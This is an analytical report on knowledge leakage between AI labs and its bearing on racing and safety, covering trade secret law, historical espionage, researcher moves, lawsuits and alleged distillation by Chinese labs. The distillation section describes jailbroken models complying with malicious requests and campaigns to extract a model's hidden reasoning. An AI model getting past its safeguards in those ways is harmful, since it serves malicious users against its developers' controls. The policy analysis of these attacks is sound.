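Few of these effects reach the main American AI labs, because California rejects the doctrine. A federal trade secret law passed in 2016 leaves the choice to each state, according to Written Description's *Contigiani, Barankay & Hsu on the Innovation Costs of Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine* (2018). If California changed its position, AI labs could try to block job moves that they can't prevent now.

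### What stronger trade secret statutes did

From the early 1980s, most states also passed versions of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which made it easier to sue anyone who obtained a secret improperly. The act doesn't forbid reverse engineering, in which a competitor works out a secret by studying the product.

If fear of leaks discourages research, these laws should have encouraged it. *Law and Innovation* (Png, 2017) found a small effect of this kind between 1979 and 1998. Research spending rose by 3.2% at the average drug company and 3.1% at the average maker of computers and office equipment, but did not change significantly among makers of soap or industrial machinery. The increase was greater at larger companies. Frontier labs are large and do a lot of research, so they might respond more than the average firm, but a change of 3% would barely affect a race.

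Patents moved the other way, and by much more. *Secrecy and Patents*, also by Png, found that the act was associated with 38.6% fewer patents. A fall that large while research spending was steady or rising probably reflects a switch to secrecy much more than a loss of inventions. *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation* (Ganglmair and Reimers, 2024) found that patents on processes fell disproportionately. Processes are easier to hide than products because customers never see them. AI training methods are processes, so stronger trade secret protection could lead labs to publish even less about how they train models.

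*Trade Secrets Laws and Technology Spillovers* (Wang, 2023) provides the most direct estimate of leakage, using data on listed American firms from 1980 to 2015. Wang measured the amount of research done by each firm's technological neighbours, separating those in states with the act from those in states without it. A firm's patents responded 27% less to the research of neighbours that the act protected, and its own research spending responded 51% less. Fewer inventors also moved from those neighbours.

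The drop in the response of research spending suggests that firms do more research when they can learn from others, as Cohen and Levinthal argued. This matters for the argument about racing because blocking leaks may then slow followers by more than the loss of the leaked knowledge alone would. The 27% figure is harder to interpret because part of it may reflect secrecy.

### What spying did for the Soviet atomic bomb

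Two physicists at the Manhattan Project, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a core of plutonium until it starts a chain reaction. Having two sources made it less likely that the design was American disinformation. That mattered to the leaders of the Soviet programme, who had reason to fear execution if the first test failed.

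The design also helped the Soviets get around a shortage of high-quality uranium ore, which the Western Allies had tried to buy up worldwide. With the poor ore available to them, the Soviets would have struggled to separate enough uranium-235 for a simpler bomb, but they could use it to make plutonium. A stolen technique that saves computing power could similarly help an AI lab get around chip controls.

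Spies delivered about 10,000 pages of technical material on methods of separating uranium, the design of a separation plant, and the bomb itself. Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees spied for the Soviets, though several of those who did were senior.

Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States government also released the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project that left out the most advanced technical details. Soviet engineers used it as a guide to separation methods, a checklist of problems to solve and a textbook for thousands of new recruits. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the omitted details were the secrets worth keeping. His critics replied that knowing the general outline of a successful programme would save a rival the most time. The historian Michael Gordin judges that the critics were "more right than wrong".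 The release of OpenAI's o1 helped competitors in a similar way.

The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American bomb on August 29, 1949. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, estimates that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. If so, spying saved two or three years and cut the American lead from six or seven years to four. Gordin is less sure that spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists spent so much effort checking what the spies sent, but he accepts that it greatly reduced their uncertainty. Checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, so spying probably saved some time, though Holloway's estimate of how much rests on expert judgement.

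Holloway also credits the Soviet Union's strong schools of physics and competent engineers, without which the material would have been of little use. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) reports that Soviet spying on ordinary industry often led to technical dead ends, partly because backward economies have trouble absorbing stolen technology.

The end of the American nuclear monopoly changed how both sides behaved, but neither took it as a reason to slow down. In January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, President Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. Stalin had earlier refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South, but later that year he supported one, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans from intervening.

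Writers on the case disagree about whether the spying itself made the two countries more hostile. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe suggest that the exposure of the British physicist Alan Nunn May as a Soviet spy in 1946 may have reduced the chance of putting nuclear weapons under international control. Sceptics reply that even allies spy on each other, and that the two countries had much deeper reasons for distrust. An unexpected spy in a very sensitive post probably does more harm than one the victim had assumed was there.

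In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the follower's enmity affects the risk of disaster but the leader's does not, so a theft would add more risk if the victim's retaliation made the thief, who is the follower, more hostile. If a theft narrows the gap from 0.4 to 0.2 and the follower's enmity is 0.4, the risk is 50%. If retaliation raised that enmity to 0.5, the risk would be 60%.

### What East Germany gained from stolen technology

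The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, kept a database of 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that its informants in the West supplied between 1968 and 1989. The database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. Each entry is dated and has keywords that economists can use to identify the industry it concerns.

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) used the database to estimate how the thefts affected East German productivity, meaning the output an industry gets from given amounts of labour and capital. It compared the flow of information about each industry with later changes in the productivity gap between West and East Germany. It estimates that without the espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. A 2017 working paper version implied a reduction of only about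 6%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even with the stolen information, West German industry was almost three times as productive as East German industry in 1989.

Fast-advancing West German industries may have produced more secrets to steal, which would distort the comparison. The economists therefore tested whether the thefts also predicted the gaps between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which received none of the information. They found no such pattern.

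The Stasi rated only 2.8% of the items it assessed as "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect on productivity. Items with low ratings also seemed to raise productivity, which is hard to explain.

East Germany gained most where it was already close behind. A given flow of information had about 12 times as much effect in the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gap as in the quarter with the largest gap, where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. If AI labs are similar, a theft would help a lab that is three months behind more than one that is two years behind, even though the weaker lab has more to learn.

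Stolen knowledge also replaced some of East Germany's own research. Industries that received more of it applied for fewer patents afterwards, although the evidence is only moderately strong (*p* = 0.07 on the more cautious test). Glitz and Meyersson simulated East Germany without espionage and found that extra domestic research would have made up roughly a quarter of the lost productivity. The stolen information was therefore worth less to the country than it first appears.

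The atomic programme was different, because the Soviets had to build a huge research effort and a new industry to use what the spies sent. A theft seems more likely to displace the thief's own research if it supplies a finished answer, and to increase that research if the thief needs skilled people to apply it. Stolen AI model weights are closer to a finished answer, while a stolen training method is closer to the atomic case.

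### The theft of the 1-megabit chip

Electronics was the Stasi's main target, and Stasi records document one semiconductor theft in detail. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, the head of the East German optics and electronics company Carl Zeiss Jena, asked for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip. In May 1988 an informant code-named "Zelter" delivered information on how to manufacture highly integrated circuits, and in June the Stasi received a memory chip. In September, almost two years after the request, another informant, "Joker", supplied the technology for the 1-megabit chip.

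West Germany's lead still grew. Its productivity in computers and electronics was 376% higher than East Germany's in 1972 and 416% higher in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the gap would have reached 562% without espionage, so stealing slowed its growth but didn't stop it. Two years is a long time in such a fast-moving field, and the leader may already be making something better by the time a factory can use a stolen design.

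The thefts don't seem to have provoked much of a security response either. Glitz and Meyersson found no evidence that West German authorities stepped up counterintelligence in the fastest-advancing industries. The authorities also exposed very few of the informants, and companies can't respond to thefts they haven't noticed.

### What victims do after a theft

*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) collects 164 publicly known attempts to steal business secrets from American companies. China was the beneficiary in 79% of them. Kao and Tadepalli compared each victim with other firms in its industry. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending were both about 40% lower than they would otherwise have been.

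The companies targeted in the 38 failed attempts did not decline, which suggests that thieves weren't simply picking companies that were about to decline. The difference between the targets of successful and failed attempts is statistically clear for revenue but not for research spending.

These losses are weaker evidence than they seem that leakage makes racing less rewarding, because research spending fell only in industries with many competitors. In industries with a few large sellers, victims kept up their research, perhaps because they still earned enough to pay for it. Revenue also fell more in industries that spend little on research than in those where technology soon becomes obsolete. Frontier AI has few leading companies and moves very fast, so a theft would probably reduce a lab's research by much less than 40%. However, the reduction could be larger for the AI labs that depend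 on investors to pay for their next models, because victims' share prices fell and stayed down.

If a theft makes a lab poorer, its safety work could suffer along with its capability research. Kao and Tadepalli found that after a theft, other companies in the victim's industry became about 5% more likely to file a patent and employed 5–10% more scientists. They suggest that these companies may have been trying to get ahead of the stolen technology or to take business from the weakened victim. In AI, the same response would add to the competitive pressure to compromise on safety at labs that had lost nothing.

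The victims themselves didn't become more closed. They filed at least as many patents per dollar of research, and they were no less likely to patent with inventors in China. The number of Asian scientists they employed fell by 50%, compared with 30% for other scientists, but the difference was borderline significant (*p* = 0.07). Kao and Tadepalli think Asian scientists left because they had better offers elsewhere, since employees' reviews of the companies' inclusiveness didn't get worse. That evidence is indirect, so discrimination remains possible. Kao and Tadepalli didn't measure spending on guards, software or access controls, so victims may have tightened security in ways that didn't affect their patents and partnerships.

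Chinese exporters gained surprisingly little from espionage. In the industries it targeted, American exports fell by 60% over ten years, while Chinese exports fell at first and then returned only to their earlier level. The estimate for China is doubtful, however, because Chinese exports rose in industries where the thefts had failed. All these results also come from thefts that became public, which may be unusually serious.

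### How bombs and factories differ from AI models

| In the historical cases | In frontier AI | Effect on a theft |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviets needed reactors and plants before they could use the bomb design | Anyone with enough chips can run stolen weights | Stolen weights are useful much sooner |
| Soviet scientists checked the spies' material laboriously | A thief can test a stolen model in days | Less of the time saved goes into checking |
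| Informants sent items one by one over two decades | An intruder could copy an entire model in a single breach | One security failure can cost much more |
| A bomb design stayed useful for years | Better models appear within months | The advantage fades sooner |
| Embargoes closed off most legal ways to learn | Labs also learn from hiring, papers and rivals' products | The follower may have caught up soon anyway |

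The first three differences make a theft from an AI lab more damaging than the historical cases suggest, and the last two make it less damaging. A thief with stolen weights could match the leader's released model almost immediately. But it would still need its own researchers to build the next model, and East Germany's experience suggests that easy access to stolen technology can weaken in-house research.

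Another difference between atomic bombs and AI models is that a bomb causes a catastrophe mainly if someone decides to use it, so the shorter American lead mattered chiefly for deterrence and war. An AI lab could cause a catastrophe by accident, so it matters whether the lab responds to a theft by shortening its tests.

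## Judging researcher moves between AI labs

A researcher who changes labs brings knowledge to the new employer, as a stolen file would, but also stops working for the old one. Suppose a move saves the new lab a month of work and sets the old lab back a month. If the researcher goes from the leader to the follower, a three-month lead shrinks to one month. If the researcher goes the other way, the lead grows to four months, or five if the follower knew something the leader didn't. So the first thing to find out is whether the researcher is leaving the leader or the follower.

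### Where researchers have been going

Meta started a new round of recruiting in the summer of 2025 to staff a unit called Superintelligence Labs. According to OODA Loop, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, often made the offers himself, including to people at OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive replied that only a few senior people could expect anything like that.

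Very large sums don't always keep researchers for long. In 2024 Google paid over $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, and part of his team from the start-up Character.ai. He left for OpenAI in June 2026 (Axios, *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, 2026). Two days after Shazeer announced his move, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, said he was going to Anthropic. The Next Web (2026) then reported that two more Google researchers, one working on coding for Gemini and the other on pretraining, planned to join Anthropic.

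Chinese labs have the same problem. *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* ("A ten-million salary is no match for a ten-billion valuation: AI stars look down on big companies") (万, 2026) lists leading authors on DeepSeek's first language model, V3 and R1 who left for Tencent, Xiaomi and ByteDance. ByteDance is rumoured to have offered the R1 author close to 100 million yuan (about $14 million).

Other researchers leave to start their own labs. Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Core Automation. Fortune (2026) reports that David Silver, one of DeepMind's earliest employees, founded Ineffable Intelligence. In August 2026, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop. Google tried to keep them and, when that failed, planned to buy a stake in the new company.

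The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to one in Anthropic's favor. The data firm Zeki looked only at research and advanced engineering staff. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI (Fortune, 2026).

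| Company | Engineers hired per engineer lost, 2025 (SignalFire) | Research and advanced engineering staff hired per person lost (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.7 | 22 (2025) |
| OpenAI | 2.2 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 2.1 | 3 (2025) |
| Google | 1.2 | About 2 (DeepMind only, third quarter of 2026) |

The two firms rank the labs in the same order, but their ratios for Anthropic differ by a factor of eight, probably because they count different kinds of staff. A ratio of hires to losses mostly measures how fast a company is growing. A lab with a ratio of 22 can still lose the one person whose knowledge a rival most needs, and neither firm's ratios show how many people moved between any two labs.

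### What a researcher may take to a new job

California lets nearly all of these researchers start work at a rival the day after they leave. Its ban on noncompetes has covered agreements signed in other states since 2024, and employees can sue a company that tries to enforce one. The Federal Trade Commission's rule against noncompetes failed, which left other states' laws in place, but that makes little difference to labs based in San Francisco and Silicon Valley. California also rejects the inevitable disclosure doctrine, so a lab can't block a move merely because of what the researcher knows.

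Researchers who change labs can take their skills, their general knowledge of the field and anything their old lab has published. They can't take files or code, or pass on a specific secret, even from memory. For example, they can use their skill at diagnosing unstable training runs, but they can't reveal the exact proportions of the old lab's data mix. Knowledge of what failed is harder to classify. American law can protect it as a trade secret, but it would be very hard to prove that a researcher skipped an experiment at the new lab because they remembered it failing at the old one.

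Britain gives employers more power, which matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. English courts will enforce a noncompete that goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect its business. Employers can also put departing staff on "garden leave", a notice period in which they are paid but stay away from work. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was holding some British staff to noncompetes of six months, and some senior researchers to a year, while continuing to pay them. Fortune (2025) mentions strict noncompetes and very high pay among the ways companies were trying to keep AI researchers.

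These rules may change. In November 2025 the British government asked for views on several reforms, ranging from limiting the length of noncompetes to banning them. A DeepMind researcher who moves to San Francisco might also argue that California law already voids the noncompete, though an English court could disagree.

The effect of a waiting period depends on how long the secret would have lasted if the researcher had stayed. For example, a technique that doubles efficiency would move a rival that is also buying chips ahead by about 2.5 months, or less if the rival is about to find it anyway when the researcher arrives.

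| Rival would find the technique anyway after | Months saved with no wait | Three-month wait | Six-month wait | Twelve-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 months | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 18 months | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A six-month wait before joining a rival would have fully protected a secret like the method behind o1, which DeepSeek matched in four months. But if a secret would otherwise have held for a year and a half, the researcher could still pass it on after the wait. The wait does little about tacit knowledge, since a good researcher's judgement is still good after a year away from work, although some of the details will be out of date. It also keeps the researcher from working for anyone, so it slows the rival even when no secret is left to protect.

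### Why xAI's lawsuit failed

In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to get xAI's secrets. The case centred on Xuechen Li, a senior engineer who had worked on xAI's Grok models and whom OpenAI was recruiting. xAI also accused another engineer of copying source code and a finance executive of taking knowledge of how the company builds data centres so quickly.

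Judge Rita Lin dismissed this first version in February 2026. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and instead pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She gave xAI three weeks to try again. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she refused xAI's request for a six-month pause to look for more evidence and said the company should have investigated before it sued.

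The second version focused on a presentation that Li gave during recruitment. xAI argued that OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and in other methods that Li understood. It said OpenAI knew that its next ChatGPT update couldn't compete with Grok 4 at complex reasoning, which gave OpenAI a motive to get secrets from him.

On June 15 Lin dismissed the case for good. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. She wrote that interviewers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that a different ruling could make employers liable whenever they asked. OpenAI said that Li never worked for it and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. xAI is suing Li separately,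 and he denies wrongdoing.

On a motion to dismiss, a judge considers whether the alleged conduct, if it happened, would be illegal, so Lin didn't decide whether any secrets had passed to OpenAI. Her ruling shows how hard it is for a lab to get far enough in court to find out. To win, xAI would have needed to show that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used a secret, and most of the evidence would be on OpenAI's computers. But a court normally lets one company search another's records only after the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss.

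The problem is worse in model research because rivals often make the same discovery independently. If OpenAI's reinforcement learning had improved sharply after Li's presentation, OpenAI could have said that its own researchers had found the improvement, and an outsider could not have told whether that was true.

Anyone judging a leak should therefore put little weight on whether a lawsuit succeeded. A lab can also learn something by interviewing candidates without hiring them. Candidates are still not allowed to reveal secrets, but after Lin's ruling a lab takes little legal risk by asking them to describe their work.

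### What Apple had that xAI lacked

Apple's suit against OpenAI has gone much better so far. It concerns consumer devices, which OpenAI wants to start selling, rather than model training. In its July complaint, Apple (2026) accuses Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who left for OpenAI in January, of keeping a work laptop and using a login bug to download dozens of confidential hardware files. It also accuses Tang Tan, OpenAI's hardware chief and a former Apple vice president, of telling job candidates to bring "actual parts" to interviews for "show and tell". Apple says OpenAI also got one of its suppliers to carry out a secret metal-finishing technique by misleading the supplier into thinking Apple had agreed.

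OpenAI and both men deny the allegations. OpenAI's *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) includes messages in which Apple employees kept asking Liu for help after he had left. One asked for a "brief refresh" on a technical point three weeks after Liu's last day. OpenAI chose which messages to publish, but they show former colleagues using Liu's knowledge as if he still worked at Apple.

At a hearing in October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. OpenAI then agreed to stay away from the disputed information and to copy 14 employees' devices for inspection, according to MacDailyNews' *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets* (2026). Apple now says OpenAI "has already been ordered" to stop. That is an overstatement, because OpenAI agreed voluntarily, though the judge can enforce the agreement. He hasn't ruled on whether anyone stole anything.

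OpenAI countersued on November 27. It says Apple encourages staff to mix personal and work accounts, makes the accounts hard to separate when they leave, and can then accuse almost anyone of theft. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling this "a trap that can be sprung whenever Apple sees an opportunity". OpenAI also accuses Apple of rehiring a man who had spent six months at OpenAI and took confidential files about OpenAI's devices. Apple had earlier said it found no evidence of this. The trial of Apple's claims is due in July 2027.

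Apple has an advantage over xAI because its evidence came from its own server logs, messages left on its own laptops and suppliers it could talk to. Hardware secrets also leave traces, such as a drawing, a part or a factory process, whereas a researcher can remember which training method worked without leaving any.

The case also gives a rough idea of how few moves may involve theft. Of the 400 people who went from Apple to OpenAI, the agreement covers the devices of 14, or 3.5%. Apple's own lawyer told the judge, "They don't have 400 bad apples." The other employees still took skill and judgement with them, which they don't have to give back.

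### Whether moves bring the labs level

Researcher moves narrow the gap between labs only if they carry knowledge from leading labs to trailing ones. The largest flow of researchers in the Zeki data is from DeepMind to Anthropic. The two labs were almost tied on Epoch AI's index in May 2026, and Anthropic was ahead by December. Researchers seem to prefer labs that look likely to win, which would tend to widen leads.

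Meta is the best example of a lab catching up after hiring from its rivals. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025, and after a year of recruiting from rivals it had a model within about four months of OpenAI's. Meta also spent enormous amounts on chips that year, so hiring explains only part of the improvement, and no one has worked out how much.

Google's case suggests how much departures can set a lab back. Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026 Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates, and that Google's best released model trailed those of four American rivals and at least one Chinese lab. 万 cites an Axios report that low morale and staff losses contributed to the delay. Yet by December Google's best model matched the score of OpenAI's on Artificial Analysis' index. If departures set Google back, it was probably by months, and a company with its chips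 and thousands of remaining engineers could make up the loss.

The leading American labs would probably be closely matched even without staff moves, since they can reproduce much of each other's work from public clues, though the moves help keep them close. By Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a smaller lead reduces how much safety the leader can maintain while staying ahead. But few of these labs have a long lead that a single departure could destroy. A move from one of them to a lab a year behind could matter more, if that lab has the chips to use what the researcher knows.

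### How labs have responded

Most recorded responses are attempts to keep researchers from leaving. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called his team's stability perhaps the company's biggest risk. According to 万, Liang offers stock options, sets no performance targets and leaves researchers about half of each day to explore their own ideas. Other companies have raised pay or sued, and DeepMind has used noncompetes.

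There is less evidence on whether departures lead labs to become more secretive or restrict internal access. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepMind had begun to hold back some research papers, but to protect its position against competitors in general. Anthropic has narrowed access to its full risk reports and has also given other reasons. It is reasonable to infer that labs also divide up knowledge so that each departing researcher takes less with them, but neither company has cited departures as its reason.

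No lab is publicly known to have cut its safety tests because a researcher went to a rival. There is also no sign that free movement has made labs less keen to race. Google lost Shazeer to a competitor less than two years after it paid for his return, and companies still offer huge sums to people who can leave at any time. They would probably not pay researchers so much if they expected leaks to wipe out the reward for new discoveries.

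### Researchers who leave over safety

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers as leading a rebellion at their own companies. These researchers have influence partly because they could leave, and they lose that leverage once they do. California law makes the threat to leave credible, but a DeepMind researcher in London whose noncompete lasts a year can threaten less credibly. So noncompetes may protect a lab's lead while reducing its employees' power to insist on caution.

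A departure can also weaken a lab's safety work directly. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic, where he continued the same kind of research but no longer did it for the lab he had criticised. If both labs are building models that could cause a catastrophe, such a move is bad for safety overall, because an extra safety researcher usually helps most where there are fewest. The move looks better if OpenAI would have ignored his advice anyway.

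Founding a new lab carries a larger risk. In Gan's model, three evenly matched labs will each accept a month's delay only if it is worth at least 8.3%. With four such labs and the other numbers unchanged, the same formula gives about 12%, so the labs would turn down more delays. This applies only if the new lab matches the others, and most don't. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines have famous founders but far fewer chips than OpenAI or Google, so they probably add little pressure for now.

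Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety, has become one of the leading AI labs. It has published a safety policy that other labs imitated, and it has delayed training its next model. It has also become a competitor that every other lab worries about, and it gave up its pledge to stop training partly because of its rivals. Whether Anthropic has made the world safer depends on what OpenAI and Google would have done without it, which nobody knows. A researcher who left to start a lab for the same reason today would be joining a more crowded race and would be less likely to set a new example for the others.

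Safety researchers don't always keep working on safety. Lilian Weng led safety research at OpenAI before co-founding Thinking Machines. In the summer of 2026, she became the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up within a year. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cites a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement.

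## Judging distillation and theft by foreign labs

A Chinese lab can learn from an American rival without hiring any of its staff. It can train on what the rival's models write, and it could take much more through a spy or an intruder. Some Americans conclude that the US should protect its lead so that its labs have time to be careful, while others conclude that American labs must not slow down at all.

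### What distillation transfers

In distillation, a student model learns from the answers of a teacher model. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A lab that owns the teacher can train the student on the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next word. An outsider usually sees only the words the teacher produced, so its student learns less from each answer.

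Answers that include the reasoning are especially valuable because the student can learn the method as well as the result. A teacher can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, which saves the follower some of the work of building its own grading system.

The student may become nearly as good as the teacher at the tasks it copied, but it won't get much further by imitation without the teacher's training methods. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, points out that a student much smaller than its teacher benefits less from copying, so a lab short of chips gains less.

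In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher model's safeguards. In an American government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. This doesn't show that distillation caused the difference, since DeepSeek decided how much safety training to do. But if copying spreads abilities faster than safeguards, it adds risk even when the leading lab changes nothing about its own work.

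### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic published its allegations against three Chinese labs in February 2026. Most of the 16 million exchanges it counted came from the least famous of the three.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What the lab was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
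| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers and censored replies to political questions |

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses and other technical records, in some cases to individual researchers. The three companies had not replied to Fox News when it reported the allegations.

The totals are hard to interpret on their own. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek describes using about 800,000 worked examples to train several smaller open models to reason well. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could therefore be plenty for this kind of training, and DeepSeek's 150,000 are not trivial. But a single coding task can take dozens of exchanges, so the number of useful examples may be far lower than the totals.

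The White House issued a memo in April on "industrial-scale" copying, which Axios covered in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out only 15 days before K3 and joked that training a frontier model so fast would be a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes researchers who called the accusation "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

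Anthropic had in fact launched Fable 5 on June 9, five weeks before K3. That gap is still too short for K3 to be mainly a copy of Fable, so Xian has a point. But a lab can add distilled answers late in training. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

On September 8 three US agencies, including the FBI, added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list of accused companies. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they gave no direct evidence for this. The agencies' case against DeepSeek lists models such as GPT-5, which came out months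 after the first versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and could have helped only with later updates.

China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures. It also defended distillation as a common practice that American companies use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in a state-run newspaper. Beijing had made a counter-accusation in July, which Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) covers.

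At the end of September, OpenAI said it had stopped a campaign, begun in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of the campaign, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence of the link.

Several American companies describe similar behaviour, so large-scale copying probably took place. How much each lab copied is less certain, because outsiders can't check the records and the accusers compete with the accused.

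### How much of China's progress comes from copying

Jacob Klein, speaking for Anthropic, described the three labs' gains to Fox News as "meaningful" and "substantial" but couldn't quantify them precisely.

The only estimate in months of how much distillation helps Chinese labs comes from American industry. IFP puts the US lead at about eight months and reports an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven more. If both figures are right, Chinese labs would be about 15 months behind without distillation, so distillation closes nearly half of that gap. American companies want the government to act against distillation, so they have a reason to prefer a high estimate.

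Other evidence suggests that copying is only part of the explanation. Epoch AI found heavy spending on experiments at MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), and some of the researchers Shen quotes credit K3 with technical innovations of its own. Just Security takes a middle position, that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That seems right, but it doesn't narrow the wide range between a few weeks and seven months.

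### Theft by insiders and intruders

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while he was involved with two technology companies in China. The files described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains AI models. The Justice Department indicted him in 2024. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of trade secret theft and economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government.

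The case shows that prosecutors can win when an employee leaves a trail of copied files. But a conviction does little to protect a lab's lead, except perhaps by deterring other employees. The verdict came almost three years after the last of the copying, which would have given a lab trying to catch up plenty of time to use the files.

Stealing a lab's weights would reduce its lead more than stealing its files about data centres. Weights have leaked before. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama weights online after Meta shared them with researchers, and in 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model. Neither leak involved a foreign lab breaking in. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US agencies accuse Chinese labs of copying models' outputs, not of stealing weights.

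IFP thinks that well-funded groups with state backing could steal model weights now and that AI companies couldn't stop them. A state that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet, so public cases are a poor guide to how often it happens.

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about an AI race, which they ran between 2020 and 2024. Teams played the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. Thefts in the last turn were especially destabilising because they suddenly changed who could finish first.

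In the games, the companies almost always raced when all research was public, whereas Gan's model predicts that instant sharing would remove the reason to race. No team ever delayed deploying its most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

Theft was frequent in these games partly because the rules gave teams hacking power to spend and made hacking one way to win. Players also had nothing real to lose in a catastrophe. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who didn't compare games with and without theft. These findings are better evidence that theft is tempting in a close race than of how often real labs or governments would try it.

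### The argument for a lead of 12 to 24 months

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese labs if distillation and access to restricted chips, which keep those labs close, are both cut off. Chinese labs get access to the chips by smuggling them or by renting them in data centres abroad. Anthropic expects such a lead to grow, because a lab with more computing power can run more experiments and find better algorithms.

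IFP gives a similar total and breaks it down.

| Part of the lead | Months, according to IFP |
|---|---|
| Present lead, with about ten times China's computing power | About 8 |
| Stopping distillation | About 7 more |
| Raising the advantage in computing power to well over 100 times | "Several" more |
| Best case | Over 24 |

The figures for chips are plausible. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, each tenfold advantage in training computation is worth a little over eight months, so a hundredfold advantage would be worth nearly 17. Adding seven months for distillation gives about two years. But the sum probably counts some months twice. If tighter controls left Chinese labs with fewer chips, they would get less out of distillation, so stopping it would add less than seven months.

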